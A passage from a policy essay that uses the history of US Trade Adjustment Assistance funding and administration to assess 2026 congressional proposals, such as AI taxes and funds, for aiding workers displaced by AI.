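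That left about $4 million for new courses, enough for perhaps 1,500 people at the usual cost. The Labor Department had begun delaying, rejecting or cutting back states' training proposals before the end of the first quarter. The House approved another $20 million in April, but the Senate had not voted by early May. The problem returned after 2001, when GAO found that some states had stopped enrolling workers in training because they had run out of money.

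Congress later raised the limit, and the 2015 rules capped combined spending on training and related services at $450 million a year. At the 2021 average of $13,724 a course, that would pay for about 33,000 people. This was more than enough for the 10,900 who trained that year, but it would be far too little for a program open to all displaced workers. The Office of Technology Assessment expected 20 to 30 percent of participants in a well-run project to choose retraining. If a fifth of the 1.1 million long-tenured workers displaced each year did so, their courses would cost about $3 billion. A limit on spending per person would control costs without shutting out workers laid off after the money runs out.

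Staffing had a similar weakness. States received administrative money as a percentage of their training and relocation grants, paid only after the department approved those grants. Several states told the Office of Technology Assessment that with money at the start of the year they could hire permanent staff, advise workers properly and file petitions sooner. But it was hard to decide how much to send each state, since nobody could predict where imports would close plants. It would be just as hard to predict where AI will cut jobs, so a program could pay every state a basic amount and add more when layoff notices rose.

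Money that Congress had approved didn't always arrive either. The Reagan administration wanted to abolish TAA's program for firms, and by the end of April 1987 the Commerce Department had released only $2.2 million of the $13.9 million set aside for it that year. Most of the centers that advised firms were down to skeleton staffs and couldn't take on new clients. The Office of Technology Assessment suggested that Congress set a legal deadline for the department to approve full-year grants.

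### The trust fund that never opened

The Trade Act of 1974 provided for a TAA trust fund that would grow with imports, but the government never set it up. Under both Carter and Reagan, the White House budget office wanted programs to compete for general revenue every year and feared losing control of spending. Supporters replied that nobody can forecast layoffs a year ahead and that extra appropriations come slowly.

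Senators revived the idea in 1985, when TAA was about to expire. The Senate Finance Committee held a hearing that year on two bills, one from Bill Bradley of New Jersey, that would have paid for the program with a small fee on imports. A later version would have told the president to seek other countries' agreement to the fee, but would have imposed it after two years even if they didn't agree. Opponents thought that breaking the trade treaty would invite other countries to do the same. That version failed in December 1985, and a bill the House passed in 1987 would have delayed the fee until the treaty changed.

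A duty of 0.05 percent on the roughly $400 billion of goods the United States imported in 1987 would have covered TAA's projected cost of about $200 million. The rate could also have risen when the fund ran low and fallen when it recovered, as employers' unemployment insurance taxes do. The Office of Technology Assessment offered the Forest Service as another model. It pays for firefighting from a special account that Congress refills afterwards.

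An AI equivalent would be harder to design. Customs officers count imports at the border, but nobody counts the work that AI does. Governments can tax an AI company's sales, but that tax could miss an insurer that runs a free model on its own computers. The fund would also need to be able to borrow, because layoffs could come before the revenue, or a recession could cut AI sales as claims rose. And it would need authority to pay benefits without a yearly vote in Congress, perhaps up to a ceiling that Congress could raise.

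Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from AI use, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Extending TAA's benefits to everyone displaced in a year would cost nearly $15 billion, which would require about $500 billion of taxable revenue at that rate. Covering only long-tenured workers would require a little under $220 billion of taxable revenue.

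### Aid to places

TAA offered very little to towns that lost a major employer. The first attempt to help them was a loan and grant program that Congress created in 1993 for counties hurt by the North American Free Trade Agreement. Its total was less than $45 million. Divided among 100 counties, that would be less than $450,000 each, or less than $750 for every worker laid off at a plant like the car-parts factory.

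A broader program, TAA for Communities, passed the Senate in 2002, but negotiators dropped it from the final bill. Congress enacted a version in 2009 and had repealed it by 2012, on the grounds that it duplicated the work of the Commerce Department's Economic Development Administration. Leibenluft thinks that agency's ordinary budget has been far too small for the task. In 2025 the administration proposed abolishing the agency as well, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Firms* (2025).

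Place-based aid can start later than workers' benefits because the damage to a town builds up over years. A slow indicator such as the local employment rate would be enough to trigger it. But the three-year delay after 1993 came from setting up the program from scratch, and a trigger would not shorten that kind of delay unless an agency already had rules and staff in place.

### Who would pay, and who would decide

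Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act in September 2026. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026) describes three new taxes on the largest technology companies, covering digital advertising, AI use and AI firms' "excess profits". The taxes would finance an AI Horizon Fund, overseen by a council with members from labor, higher education and workforce development. Congress would start the fund with $30 billion, which the fund would repay to the Treasury over time.

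Of the three taxes, the one on advertising would raise money at once, but its revenue would have little to do with whether AI is displacing workers. The excess profits tax might raise little for years while AI firms spend heavily on data centers. The tax on use would follow AI adoption most closely. Kelly's office did not immediately respond when Roll Call asked how much the taxes would raise, and in late September the bill had no co-sponsors.

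The bill would raise unemployment benefits to at least 75 percent of lost wages for 26 weeks. The increase would apply whether the economy was strong or weak, so nobody would have to decide when to release it, but Roll Call mentions no threshold that would extend benefits past 26 weeks. When unemployment is low, states pay roughly $35 billion a year in regular benefits, which replace around 40 percent of wages on average. A 75 percent floor could add $30 billion a year, which would use up the starting money in about a year.

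The fund would also pay for grants, including some for paid service jobs that lead to careers relying on human judgment and contact. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, argues that service jobs could give experience to entry-level workers whom AI is displacing (*Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act*, 2026, a set of endorsements that Kelly published). A service job would help the accounting graduate more than any extension of UI, but only once someone had created one for her.

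| Proposal | Source of money | Who controls spending | What is automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly's AI Horizon Fund | Taxes on digital ads, AI use and excess AI profits, plus $30 billion to start | A council of experts | Higher UI for every claimant |
| Casar's AI tax | A tax on tokens or on AI revenue, whichever raises more | Officials who award grants for public jobs | The tax rate, which rises with unemployment |
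| Sanders's sovereign wealth fund | Half the shares of the largest AI companies | A seven-member board that the president appoints and the Senate confirms | The tax on each new company that grows large enough |

Senator Bernie Sanders's plan, which he introduced in June 2026, would instead give money to the public whether or not anyone had lost a job. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a summary of the bill, compares the proposed fund to Alaska's state fund, which paid every resident $1,000 in 2025. Sanders also wants the fund to vote its shares, and CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* reports that he expects board members to oppose decisions that would cause widespread job losses. If the fund were used for emergency money, it would have to sell shares unless the companies paid large dividends, quite possibly in a slump when prices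 were low.

Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren have proposed taxes aimed at data centers, and Warren's would be based partly on energy use. Energy use is easier to measure than AI use, but more efficient chips would shrink the revenue without reducing job losses.

### The objections

Critics always complained about the cost of TAA. Cato Institute's *Trading Down* notes that the 2002 expansion more than doubled it, to nearly $1 billion in fiscal year 2006, but concedes that this was small beside the gains from freer trade. The objection is stronger against a program for all displaced workers, which might cost fifteen times as much.

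In *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, objected that a proposed expansion of the program would be funded by delaying tax cuts for multinational firms, which it said would probably leave more workers needing help. AI companies could similarly argue that taxing a new technology sends investment abroad or slows the growth that creates new jobs.

A 3 percent tax seems too small to do much to discourage employers from replacing workers with AI. Suppose a bank pays $5,000 a year for a voice assistant that replaces a call-center agent earning $42,000. The tax adds $150, while dismissing her saves the bank about $3,200 a year in Social Security and Medicare taxes. Bill Gates similarly argues that the present tax system nudges employers toward replacing people with machines. A fairer criticism is that the tax would apply to an assistant that helps the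 agent as well as to one that replaces her.

Waiting for an AI tax to fund automatic aid is also risky, because help for workers would again depend on winning a larger argument. For this reason, Leibenluft warns against using adjustment aid as a bargaining chip. Congress could fund the aid from general revenue or payroll taxes instead of an AI tax.

### What has to exist before a trigger fires

- A standing appropriation, with no end date and no yearly ceiling on benefits that workers have a legal right to. Services such as counseling and training need a budget that grows with the number of people who qualify.
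- Permanent staff in every state, with money for them at the start of the year. An agency that waits for the trigger before hiring will spend the first months of the crisis training people.
- Payment software that states have already tested on the new terms. Slow payment is an old problem. GAO's *Worker Adjustment Assistance Under the Trade Act of 1974* (1978) found that TAA's weekly payments in New England were usually late and often wrong, long before states had to build new benefits in the pandemic. Each state could run sample claims through its system once a year and publish the results.
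- A named official who must announce by a fixed date whether the threshold has been met, and a rule that the benefits start anyway if the official stays silent. Nobody in the government had to answer for the years in the 1960s when TAA approved no petitions.
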